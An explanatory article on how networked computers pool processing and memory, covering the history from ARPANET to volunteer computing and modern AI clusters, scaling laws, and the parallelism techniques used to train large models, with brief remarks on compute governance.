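# Linking servers into networks to pool computing power and memory: history, mechanisms and risks

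## What it means for linked computers to act as one

Pooling computing power means using the processors or memory of many linked computers for a single job. Weather services do it to run forecasts, search companies to index the web, and AI companies to train models that would take a single chip centuries. Nearly all of the world's largest computations now run this way. Some AI policy researchers worry that if a program runs on machines in many places, under many owners, nobody may be able to inspect all of it or switch it off.

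### Nodes, links and arithmetic

A node is a computer, or a tightly wired group of computers, that takes part in a larger network as a unit. Under the broader definition in *A brief introduction to distributed systems* (Van Steen and Tanenbaum, 2016), a node can also be a software process, so one physical machine can host several nodes. A cluster is a set of nodes in one place, connected by a fast local network and run by one operator. In the classic design, the machines are nearly identical, and one of them, the master node, keeps the queue of waiting jobs and assigns the other nodes to each job in turn.

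LineShine, in Shenzhen, leads the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) lists it with 13.8 million processor cores, 304 to a chip, and a power draw of 42 megawatts. The core counts work out to about 45,000 chips.

The links that carry data between chips or nodes make up the interconnect, and bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. A home connection of 100 million bits per second takes almost seven minutes to deliver a five-gigabyte film, which is 40 billion bits. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer uses Nvidia's InfiniBand NDR200 links, which carry 200 billion bits per second and would deliver the same film in a fifth of a second.

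Latency is the delay before data sent over a link begins to arrive. Van Steen and Tanenbaum say a small message takes a few microseconds inside a building or campus. Between London and New York, the delay is at least about 28 milliseconds, because the cities are some 5,600 kilometres apart and light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Laying more fibre can increase bandwidth but cannot lower this minimum.

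The last two terms, FLOP and FLOP/s, measure the amount of computing work and the rate at which it is done, as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) rated Colossus, which belongs to the AI company xAI and was the largest machine they knew of in March 2025, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each of its 200,000 chips. A person doing one sum every second, without sleep, would need 32 million years to match what one such chip does in a second. The chip could do 28 trillion sums while it waited for a message to cross the Atlantic.

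These ratings are theoretical maxima, and real jobs run slower. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a standard benchmark, about 80% of its theoretical peak. That figure is not directly comparable to the rating of Colossus, because it is for 64-bit arithmetic and the Colossus rating is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and much faster.

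Analysts often compare stocks of different AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing rate. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI put the two largest sites it tracked in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at a combined 2.12 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly ten times what Colossus had in March 2025.

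### Connecting and pooling

Two computers are connected when they can exchange messages, and they form a pool when a single job uses them both. A laptop that fetches a web page is connected to the server, but each machine returns to its own work once the page arrives, and neither adds to the other's capacity.

The standard textbook idea in this area is the distributed system, which van Steen and Tanenbaum loosely define as a group of machines or programs, each able to act on its own, that looks to its users like a "single coherent system". They admit that no definition in the literature is satisfactory. Google Mail is an example of such a system. A user setting up a mail program enters the names of two servers, one for incoming and one for outgoing mail. The textbook *Distributed Systems* explains that a great many computers operate behind those two names, together handling some 10,000 messages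 a second.

Appearance is a weak test for pooling, though, since a tidy interface can sit in front of unrelated machines. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give a blunter definition by Michael Schroeder: several computers doing something together, with interconnections and shared state. Shared state is information on which the machines have to agree, such as which messages a user has already deleted. His definition is closer to what pooling means because it is based on the work the machines do. If the result of a job depends on what every node did, the nodes are a pool for that job, whatever the user sees.

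Linked computers pool processing or memory, and often both. They pool processing by dividing the arithmetic among many chips, and memory by splitting one program or body of data across several machines. In some computers, all the processors share the same physical memory, which makes them convenient to program, but van Steen and Tanenbaum report that builders have managed this efficiently for only a few tens of processors. In larger systems, each node has its own memory, and the program has to send messages between nodes.

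People usually link computers this way for one of three reasons. The job may be too slow on one machine. A day's work for Colossus would take one of its chips almost 550 years, if the work divided perfectly among the chips. The job may also need more memory than one machine has. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, the working memory of more than a hundred ordinary laptops. Or a single machine that could do the job may cost too much. Van Steen and Tanenbaum write that clusters became popular when personal computers had become so cheap for their speed that building a supercomputer out of them made financial sense.

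*What Is a Distributed System?*, a set of course notes from Rutgers University, lists slightly different pressures: scale, availability and coordination across distance. Only scale calls for pooling. A bank that keeps a spare server in a second city for availability only needs the spare to be ready to take over.

### How many places, how many controllers

For oversight, the two most important facts about a pool are how many places its machines are in and how many parties control them. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) classified AI training by the number of locations and the number of parties contributing machines. xAI's Grok 3 was trained by one party in one place, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by one party across several sites, and INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, by many contributors in many places. They had no example of many parties training a model in one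 place and put a question mark for that combination.

To decide where one AI supercomputer ends and the next begins, Pilz and colleagues considered four rules: a single building, a single campus, a fixed radius of a few miles, and no distance limit as long as the machines can train a large model together. A single building was too narrow because fast links often run between neighbouring buildings, and the researchers lacked the exact locations needed to apply a radius. The last rule best fits the idea of pooling, but it requires data on network connections that owners almost never publish. Pilz and colleagues chose the campus, but for 20 of their entries they could not tell whether the reported system was on one site or several.

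Control is harder still, because it has at least two parts. Each machine has an owner who can unplug it, and someone, perhaps someone else, decides what the machines do next. In a company cluster the company does both, but elsewhere the owners and the people who direct the machines are different.

| Pool | Places | Who owns the machines | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company cluster | One campus | The company | The company |
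| Cloud region | Several data centres in one area | The cloud provider | The provider allots machines; each customer runs its own programs |
| Volunteer project | Homes and offices worldwide | Members of the public | The project, through its servers |
| Blockchain network | Worldwide | The participants | No single party; the nodes follow common rules |

The volunteer project is hard to classify because it has many contributors, like the blockchain, but a single coordinator, like the company cluster. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, drew on some 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Any owner could withdraw at any moment, but one project handed out the work and could have stopped doing so.

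Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralisation, in which the machines synchronise through one server, from operational centralisation, in which one organisation assigns tasks and monitors the nodes. A fully peer-to-peer network has neither. New nodes join without anyone's approval, and other nodes verify their work. Some developers of AI training software want to achieve this, but as of mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that had. INTELLECT-1 was therefore still some way from being fully peer-to-peer, even though it had many contributors.

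A blockchain network comes closer to acting as one because every participant holds the same public ledger and the participants check each other's transactions. This lets parties who do not trust one another share a record. In the basic design, each additional node repeats checks that others have already made, which makes the ledger harder to falsify or destroy but adds little or nothing to what the network can compute.

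The terms "distributed" and "decentralised" are used inconsistently in this field. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed training" only for training run by one coordinator on machines at distant sites. "Multi-site training" is a plainer name for this, since every large model's training is already distributed across thousands of chips. By "decentralised training" they mean training on contributed machines with no central coordinator. *Distributed Systems* uses the same two words for a different contrast. It calls a system decentralised if its parts *have* to be in different places, for example because the law or mistrust keeps data where it is, and distributed if its designers spread it only as far as performance or reliability requires. By this definition, a power company's own network of remote sensors is decentralised, although it has exactly one controller. For oversight, it is more useful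 to know how many controllers a system has.

### Three hard cases

The internet connects an enormous number of machines, but it is not a pool, because no job uses them all. Van Steen and Tanenbaum remark that a few hundred million servers hold the World Wide Web, though it may seem to its users to sit on just one. A server in Lima and a server in Oslo hold unrelated pages, and neither helps deliver the other's. Some internet services are pools, however, such as the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. It is a single directory divided among many servers, and one lookup may pass through several of them.

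A cloud provider whose customers run unrelated jobs is harder to classify. One company owns all the machines, which share a site and a fast network, but at any moment they may be doing ten thousand different things. The site is then being used as ten thousand small pools or single machines, though it has the capacity of one large pool because the provider could remove the customers' jobs and give all the hardware to a single job. Supercomputer operators similarly distinguish capability systems, which exist to run one huge job, from capacity systems, which run many ordinary ones. TOP500's organisers, quoted by ITPro, see growth shifting towards capacity systems. Pilz and colleagues counted potential, including sites whose networks were too weak for efficient large-scale training, reasoning that an owner can usually upgrade the network for 10 to 20% of the cost of the whole machine. That seems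 the right choice for anyone who wants to know what an owner *could* do, but it means that a site's figure in H100-equivalents doesn't show the size of any job that runs there.

After training an AI model, a company runs many copies of it side by side to serve its users. Suppose a thousand copies answer a thousand people. The copies all started from the same parameters and look like one system to the public, but no copy's answer depends on any other's, so they are doing a thousand separate jobs.

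From outside, training a model can look almost identical to running many separate copies of it. In data parallelism, as Kryś and colleagues describe it, a thousand copies of a model each work through a different portion of the data and occasionally merge what they have learned into one set of parameters. This merging makes them a pool, even if it is infrequent. During the training of INTELLECT-1, the copies synchronised once every 38 minutes, and each group of machines worked alone the rest of the time. By the same reasoning, a thousand deployed copies would become a pool if their operator had them divide up a task and combine the results. This would require no change to the hardware, so an observer who saw only the machines and their power bills could not tell when it happened.

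### Why the number of controllers matters

Compute governance is the attempt to influence how AI develops through the chips, clusters and cloud services it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware suits this purpose because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. But regulators need someone they can order to report or stop a computation. They can reach most of today's capacity through five American companies, which owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that peer-to-peer training would leave regulators no single point of control.

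## How networks of ordinary machines replaced the single large computer

In the 1960s a computer was a room-sized machine that belonged to one institution, and researchers who needed a different one had to travel to it or do without. Since then engineers have found ever cheaper ways to make many small machines do the work of a large one. Nearly all the big pools of machines they built had a single controller, even when millions of people owned the machines.

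### The ARPANET

The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began as a way to share expensive computers. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the project at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), gave the reasons in a 1967 paper. An overloaded computer could pass work to an idle one, and people could use programs, data or special hardware at another site without copying anything to their own. In 1970 Roberts and Barry Wessler defined a computer network as a set of independent computers linked so that any two can share resources interactively.

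*A History of the ARPANET* (1981), written by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built the network's switches, describes the waste that ARPA wanted to end. The Defense Department ran hundreds of computer centres, and each had to rewrite software and reformat data that another centre already had. Staff trained on one manufacturer's machine had to retrain to use another's.

The first phase of the ARPA network ran from September 1969 to February 1971 and joined 15 sites with about 2,000 users, most of them computer scientists. *The ARPA Network* (Roberts and Wessler, 1971) listed what these users could now reach, including an algebra program at MIT and language-processing software at Bolt Beranek and Newman. Roberts and Wessler also wanted to open up special machines such as the ILLIAC, an experimental supercomputer, to people who would never have one nearby.

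Bulk data was cheaper to send by mail. Roberts and Wessler estimated that sending a million bits 1,400 miles over the network would cost about 30 cents at the expected load, compared with 3.4 cents per million bits for mailing a reel of magnetic tape. The network was faster, though, and carried a 1,000-bit message in about a tenth of a second.

Most of this traffic connected computers without pooling their resources. A researcher in Utah who ran a program at MIT was still using only one computer, the one at MIT. *A System for Interprocess Communication in a Resource Sharing Computer Network* (Walden, 1972) took a step towards pooling by describing how programs on different machines could exchange messages as if they were running on the same one.

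Each site on the ARPANET owned its computer and decided who could use it. Small, identical switching computers connected the sites. Roberts and Wessler had rejected a layout with one central switch, because its failure would have cut off every site, and instead gave every pair of sites at least two routes. Individual lines were down 2.3% of the time, but line failures cut off any given pair only about 0.4% of the time. Bolt Beranek and Newman's engineers still managed the switches centrally. From a control centre, they could inspect or change the software in any switch and load a new version across the whole network in an hour or two. In 1975 ARPA handed the network to the Defense Communications Agency.

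### The price argument

Pooling computing power became attractive when desktop computers became fast. By the early 1980s, Xerox researchers in Palo Alto had already run programs across idle office machines, including a "worm" that copied itself from one to another. In *A Case for NOW (Networks of Workstations)*, Anderson, Culler and Patterson (1994) of the University of California, Berkeley, argued on economic grounds that a building full of desktop workstations could replace the supercomputer while also doing everybody's office work.

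The argument for networks started with sales volume. Manufacturers shipped about 30,000 personal computers for every supercomputer, so they could spread development costs over many more machines. According to a rule of thumb from the computer designer Gordon Bell, each doubling of volume cuts the unit cost by 10%. A ratio of 30,000 is almost 15 doublings, which would cut the unit cost to about a fifth (0.9^15 ≈ 0.2). The gap in actual prices could be wider. In January 1994, a megabyte of memory cost $40 for a personal computer and $600 for a Cray M90.

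Small machines were also improving faster. Performance per dollar rose by 80% a year for workstations and 20 to 30% for supercomputers. Some supercomputer makers had responded by packing hundreds of workstation chips into one cabinet with a fast private network, but the extra engineering delayed these machines until a year or two after the same chips had appeared in workstations. Because chips were improving by 50% a year, a chip that was two years old had less than half the performance of a new one.

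Anderson and colleagues modelled how long different machines would take to run the main computation in a simulation of Los Angeles air pollution, to find out whether a network of workstations could do real scientific work.

| Machine | Price | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Cray C-90 supercomputer, 16 processors | $30 million | 27 seconds |
| Intel Paragon, 256 processors in one cabinet system | $10 million | 46 seconds |
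| 256 workstations on ordinary Ethernet | $4 million | 27,374 seconds |
| The same, with a faster switched network | $5 million | 2,211 seconds |
| The same, with files spread over all the disks | $5 million | 205 seconds |
| The same, with leaner messaging software | $5 million | 21 seconds |

On an ordinary office network, the workstations would have needed more than seven and a half hours because 256 fast processors had to take turns using one cable. Three improvements made them about as fast as the Cray and raised their price by a quarter. The workstation clusters in the table were hypothetical, and the model's estimates for real machines had matched measured times only to within 30%, so the difference between 21 and 27 seconds means little. The sixfold difference in price is much too large to be explained by that kind of error.

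The Berkeley group also hoped to get some of its computing power from idle workstations. They logged activity on 53 workstations for two months and found that more than 60% were available all the time, even in the daytime. In a simulation, 64 workstations could serve their usual users and also run the workload of a 32-processor supercomputer, with that workload running only 10% slower. The group also planned to borrow idle machines' memory.

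Sharing machines could be awkward for colleagues. At a Digital Equipment Corporation laboratory that already borrowed idle machines, people tapped their keyboards now and then to stop other people's programs from pushing their own work out of memory. Security was a harder problem, because anyone who took over one workstation's operating system could corrupt any job the network sent there. Anderson and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that all the machines belonged to one organisation, which could lock the building.

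In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, built a cluster called Beowulf from 16 ordinary PCs that had no office users. The PCs had Intel 486 processors and ran the free operating system Linux. A single Ethernet network was too slow to connect them, so Becker wrote software that let each PC use two at once. In 1997 groups at Los Alamos and Caltech won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for advances in high-performance computing, with two 16-processor clusters of this type. Each cost about $50,000 and ran at more than a billion floating-point operations per second.

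A university department could buy the parts for such a cluster from a shop, download the software and run its own small supercomputer without involving a supercomputer company. Whoever assembled the cluster controlled it, and the companies that sold the parts had no reason to know it existed.

### Google and MapReduce

Google built its search engine the same way, on a larger scale. In 2003 the company's engineers Luiz Barroso, Jeffrey Dean and Urs Hölzle described clusters totaling more than 15,000 PCs. They compared a rack of cheap servers, which had 176 processors and cost about $278,000, with a single high-end server, which had eight processors and cost about $758,000. The rack had 22 times as many processors for a little over a third of the price.

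Cheap machines break, however, and in a large collection some of them break every day. If a PC fails once every three years on average, 15,000 of them will produce about 14 failures a day. A programmer who wanted to use a thousand machines had to write code to divide the work, move the data around and recover from failures, and this code was often much longer than the code for the task itself.

MapReduce, which Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat presented in 2004, took over all of that. Suppose a programmer wants to count how often each word appears in a billion web pages. She writes two short functions. The first, Map, takes a page and produces a pair for every word on it, such as "harbour, 1". The second, Reduce, takes all the pairs for one word and adds them up. MapReduce then runs the job as follows:

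1. It cuts the web pages into pieces of 16 to 64 megabytes and starts copies of the program on many machines. One copy, the master, assigns tasks to the others, the workers.
2. A worker with a map task reads its piece, applies Map and saves the resulting pairs on its own disk, in numbered bins. The word determines the bin, so every worker in the cluster puts "harbour" in, say, bin 17.
3. The master gives another worker the job of handling bin 17 and a list of the places where parts of it are stored. This worker fetches them all over the network and sorts them, which puts all the "harbour" pairs next to each other.
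4. The worker applies Reduce to each word in its bin and writes the totals to a file.

The master contacts every worker at regular intervals. If a worker stops responding, the master gives its tasks to another, which is safe because a task produces the same output wherever it runs. Slow machines can be as much of a problem as failed ones, so towards the end of a job the master assigns duplicates of the unfinished tasks and accepts whichever copy finishes first.

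Dean and Ghemawat tested this by sorting a terabyte of data on about 1,800 machines, which took 891 seconds. When they killed 200 of the 1,746 workers partway through another run, the job took 933 seconds, only 5% longer. Turning off the duplicate tasks slowed the job more, to 1,283 seconds.

Engineers with no background in parallel computing could now use hundreds of machines for an afternoon, and in August 2004 Google ran more than 29,000 MapReduce jobs. The company owned the machines and decided what they ran. Each job was also controlled by a single master program. In the 2004 version, a job could survive the loss of 200 workers, but the failure of the master ended the whole computation.

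### Borrowed machines

The internet let people pool machines belonging to strangers, and an early success was in code-breaking. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA encryption system published a 129-digit number, RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could find its two prime factors. *Scientific American* printed an estimate that this would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1993 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland asked internet users for help, and about 600 people lent them some 1,600 machines. They found the factors in April 1994, after eight months.

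Their method relies on the fact from school algebra that a difference of two squares splits into factors at once. For example, 91 is 10² − 3², so it is (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. No one can find suitable squares directly for a number as long as RSA-129, but computers can build them from millions of smaller clues. Each of the volunteers' machines searched a different range for clues, without needing to communicate with the others, and sent in what it found by email. Together they found more than eight million clues. Combining the clues required all the data in one place, so the team did it on a single supercomputer, which took 45 hours.

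Almost all of the drop from 40 quadrillion years to eight months came from better algorithms and faster chips. The volunteers are sometimes given sole credit, but 1,600 machines can make a job at most 1,600 times faster than one machine of the same type.

This kind of pooling reached the general public in May 1999 with SETI@home, a screensaver that searched for signals from alien civilisations. Astronomers and computer scientists at Berkeley split recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope into files of about 350 kilobytes and sent them to volunteers. Even a slow connection was enough, because a home computer could download a file over a dial-up modem in a few minutes and then take many hours to process it.

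By July 2002 about 3.8 million people had taken part in SETI@home. Over the previous year their machines averaged 27 trillion FLOP/s, about twice the theoretical peak of ASCI White, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2001. Not all of this was useful work, because some volunteers tampered with the software to climb the project's league table, so the Berkeley team sent each file to several people and compared the answers. The project found no evidence of alien life, and it stopped sending out files in March 2020.

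That same spring, volunteers flocked to Folding@home, which was simulating the proteins of the Covid-19 virus. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list combined. This comparison somewhat overstates Folding@home's relative power. The TOP500 figures come from a demanding 64-bit benchmark that makes all of a machine's processors work closely together, whereas the volunteers' computers worked on separate pieces, many of them at lower precision. Even so, the project assembled a huge amount of computing power while owning almost none of the hardware.

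The volunteers in these projects could not redirect the search or see the whole result. The organisers could send out any work they liked but could not make anyone do it.

### How pooled machines overtook the DES cipher

In 1977 the US government adopted a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks came to rely on. Its 56-bit keys had about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶) possible values. An attacker with no better method had to try them one by one, so choosing 56 bits was a bet that no likely attacker could assemble enough computing power to try them all.

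US encryption policy in the 1990s relied on the same assumption. The government restricted exports of strong encryption, but from the end of 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would give the authorities access to keys. Critics said 56 bits was already too weak. To prove it, RSA Data Security published messages encrypted with DES and offered prizes for breaking them.

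| Date | Who found the key | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | Up to about 14,000 computers a day | 96 days |
| February 1998 | distributed.net, a volunteer project | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group | Deep Crack, one purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | distributed.net and the Electronic Frontier Foundation | Deep Crack and almost 100,000 computers | 22 hours |

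In June 1998 Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department lawyer, pointed out that it had taken 14,000 computers four months to read a single message, and argued that police forces could not work that way. A month later a machine called Deep Crack, which cost less than $250,000 to build, did the same job in under three days.

By the 1999 contest the combined machines were testing 245 billion keys per second, fast enough to try every possible key in about three and a half days. Deep Crack alone accounted for more than a third of that rate, so anyone with a quarter of a million dollars could have broken DES without volunteers. The policy had assumed that only a rich organisation could apply enough computing power to break a single message, but DESCHALL's volunteers had done so a year before Deep Crack, using a mailing list and free software, with no hardware budget.

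The government gave way in stages. In September 1998 it dropped the key-access condition for 56-bit exports. In 1999 its standards agency restricted plain DES to older systems and recommended a version that applies the cipher three times. In 2001 it adopted a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with keys of at least 128 bits. Longer keys were a practical fix because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the user's. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the number of keys by almost five thousand billion billion, an increase that no conceivable number of volunteers could offset.

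### The growth of AI clusters

At the start of 2019, the most powerful machine for AI work was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The US government owned it and used it for many kinds of science. Summit needed 13 megawatts of power and had 27,648 GPUs, chips designed for video-game graphics that were also very good at the arithmetic of AI. Sales to gamers had funded much of the chips' development, just as sales to offices had funded the development of the workstations the Berkeley group used.

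By March 2025 the leading machine was Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues estimated to need about 300 megawatts and to contain $7 billion of hardware. It had over 50 times Summit's performance because it had about seven times as many chips, each roughly eight times as fast. On paper, Colossus was about 80 times as fast as Folding@home at its peak.

Pilz and colleagues found that performance across the ten leading machines at any time grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Half of that growth came from adding chips and half from using better ones. Power needs doubled about once a year, more slowly than performance, because each new generation of chips did more computation per watt. The performance of the fastest machine on the TOP500 list grew only 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023.

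Comparing only the two famous machines gives slower growth, about 1.9-fold a year. Summit was one of a few scientific computers from 2017 and 2018 that were well ahead of the trend, and companies didn't build anything much larger until about 2021. They then quickly overtook governments. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

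Growth may have sped up since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents when Colossus opened in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus site raised it to about 760,000 in May 2026. But this trend rests on only ten estimates. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1, a range that includes the older figure of 2.5.

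The newest ranking, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from 6 November, puts Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and Stargate Abilene in Texas with 824. New Carlisle's capacity is about 80 times what Summit needed and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five, so the true order of the top three could easily differ. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

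Ranking the sites by computing power gives a different order, because some have more efficient chips. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to become first by this measure during 2026, and does not expect any site to have much more computing power than it until the second half of 2027. Neither ranking shows the size of the largest job, which may use only part of a site or, less commonly, span several campuses in multi-site training.

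The company that uses a site is often not the one that owns it. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the computers that OpenAI uses at Abilene. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2 and shares it with two other AI companies, Cursor and Anthropic, even though Anthropic is a competitor.

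## Pooling computing power: what it speeds up and what limits it

A thousand machines rarely finish a job a thousand times faster than one, because some steps have to happen in sequence and the machines lose time exchanging results and recovering from breakdowns. Engineers have eased these limits enough to train a single AI model on about 100,000 chips.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, thought that most programs would gain little from extra processors. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in everyday computing went on managing data, which had to be done in sequence. A machine dedicated to one kind of work might halve that share, but he thought it very unlikely that it could be cut to a third of its size. On those figures, a program could run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors it used. He also thought pooling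 was poor value. Two processors with a shared memory needed 2.2 times the hardware of one and did 1.8 times the work, while the prices of the time suggested that a single machine with twice the hardware would do four times as much.

Amdahl's paper contained no equations, but his argument is now known as a formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N machines, then

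speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and one of those hours is work that cannot be split among machines. A thousand machines finish the other 99 hours of work in about six minutes, so the whole job takes 1.1 hours and runs about 91 times faster. Ten thousand machines cut the six minutes to about 36 seconds, and the job runs about 99 times faster. Adding more machines cannot make it more than 100 times faster, because the one hour remains.

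In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) responded with results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics programs run there were between 0.4% and 0.8% sequential, for which Amdahl's law allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson made the problems bigger and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. He argued that people who get a faster computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, rather than the same job in less time. The extra detail adds mostly to the work that can be divided among processors, while loading and starting the program take as long as before.

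His version of the formula therefore keeps the running time fixed. If s is now the share of the pool's own running time that goes on sequential work, then

scaled speedup = N − (N − 1) × s

With 1,000 machines and a sequential share of 1%, Gustafson's law gives a speedup of 990. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which uses the sequential share of the running time on one machine instead of on the pool. If the pool runs for an hour, the sequential part takes 36 seconds. One machine would need about 990 hours for the same job, and 36 seconds is only 0.001% of that. With a share of 0.001%, Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of 990. Gustafson had to calculate the single-processor time for his enlarged problems, so his speedups are partly theoretical.

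The right formula depends on whether the job grows with the pool. Factoring RSA-129 was a job of fixed size, and the final 45 hours on one supercomputer would have remained no matter how many volunteers had joined. AI developers have behaved more like Gustafson's physicists, using each larger cluster to train a larger model on more data.

### How thousands of chips train one model

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of parameters (matrices). Training repeats a cycle called a step. The chips run a batch of text through the layers and compare the model's predictions with the words that came next. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. Finally, they adjust all the parameters slightly and take the next batch.

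Training a model involves two sequences of steps, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). Each batch has to wait for the adjustments from the previous batch, and each layer has to wait for the previous layer's output. Everything else can run in parallel. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and divided the work among them in three ways at once (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

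Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Meta used groups of eight GPUs, each holding an eighth of every matrix in the group's layers and computing part of each result. The GPUs in a group had to combine their parts after every one or two multiplications, so Meta kept each group inside one server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model by layer. Sixteen of these servers formed a chain, each holding about eight of the model's 126 layers and passing its output to the next. Together, the chain's 128 GPUs held one complete copy of the model.

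Meta then used data parallelism, running 128 of these chains side by side. Each chain held a copy of the model and processed a different portion of each batch, and the chains merged their gradients once per step. With eight GPUs per server and 16 servers per chain, the 128 chains used 16,384 GPUs.

If the chain processes its whole portion of the batch at once, 15 of its 16 servers sit idle while one works. To reduce this idle time, Meta split each portion into pieces that followed one another down the chain, and gave each server several thin slices of the model instead of one thick one. The ratio of idle time to working time is then (servers − 1) / (slices per server × pieces). With 16 servers, 16 pieces and one slice per server, the GPUs would be idle for almost as long as they worked. With eight slices per server, idle time would fall to 12% of working time.

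Developers can also divide the work in other ways. Some models contain many "experts", blocks of parameters, only a few of which are used for each word. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. In the phase of training on very long texts, Meta used context parallelism, which splits a single text among GPUs. Meta divided the work that each GPU had previously done on a text among 16 GPUs, and the number of copies of the model fell from 128 to 8.

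Engineers divide the work according to the speed of the links between GPUs. *Agora* (2026) describes the standard practice as tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline parallelism across slower links and data parallelism over the rest of the network. Meta's network could carry traffic at full speed within a pod of 3,072 GPUs, but had only a seventh of that capacity between pods. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later cluster in which messages between buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

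Amdahl's penalty also slowed Llama's training slightly. On 8,192 GPUs, each chip averaged 430 trillion FLOP/s, but on 16,384 this fell to 400 trillion, about 41% of the theoretical maximum. Doubling the number of GPUs therefore made total computing speed 1.86 times as high. Meta had kept the total batch the same size, so each copy of the model had less to compute between exchanges.

### How an all-reduce works

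The merging of gradients is an all-reduce. Every GPU begins with its own list of numbers, and every GPU has to end with the sum of all the lists. If they all sent their lists to one GPU for adding up, its link would become a bottleneck, so designers often arrange the GPUs in a ring. Suppose that there are four, A to D, and that each cuts its list into four parts:

1. A sends part 1 to B, B sends part 2 to C, C sends part 3 to D, and D sends part 4 to A. Each GPU adds what it receives to its own version of that part, so B now has the sum of A's and B's numbers for part 1.
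2. Each GPU passes on the sum it has just made. C receives part 1 from B, adds its own numbers and now has the sum for three GPUs.
3. They do this once more. D now has the complete total for part 1, A for part 2, B for part 3 and C for part 4.
4. The GPUs pass the finished totals round the ring. After three more rounds, all of them have all four totals.

With N GPUs this takes 2(N − 1) rounds, and each GPU sends 1/N of its list in each round. In total, each GPU sends 2(N − 1)/N times the length of the list, which is 1.5 times for four GPUs and almost twice for a thousand. The amount each GPU sends therefore hardly grows as the pool gets larger, but the number of rounds increases, and every round adds some latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this amount of traffic is the minimum if the GPUs do the adding themselves. Network switches that add the numbers in transit can roughly halve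 it.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 32-bit gradient takes up four bytes per parameter, or 280 gigabytes in total. If every GPU has a full copy of the model, each has to send about 560 gigabytes in every all-reduce. This takes about 11 seconds over a link of 400 billion bits (50 gigabytes) per second, the speed Meta used between its servers. Training needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). At the computing speed Meta achieved, 16,384 GPUs would finish the arithmetic for a batch of 16.8 million tokens, the size used for Llama, in 1.1 seconds, about a tenth of the time they would spend communicating.

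Splitting each copy of the model across GPUs saves the most time. If 128 GPUs share a copy, as they did for Llama, each GPU has only 2.2 gigabytes of gradients to merge, and it merges them only with the GPUs that hold the same slice in other copies. That takes about 0.09 seconds. Much of this merging can happen during the gradient calculation, which runs from the last layer back to the first, so a GPU can send the results for later layers while it computes the earlier ones.

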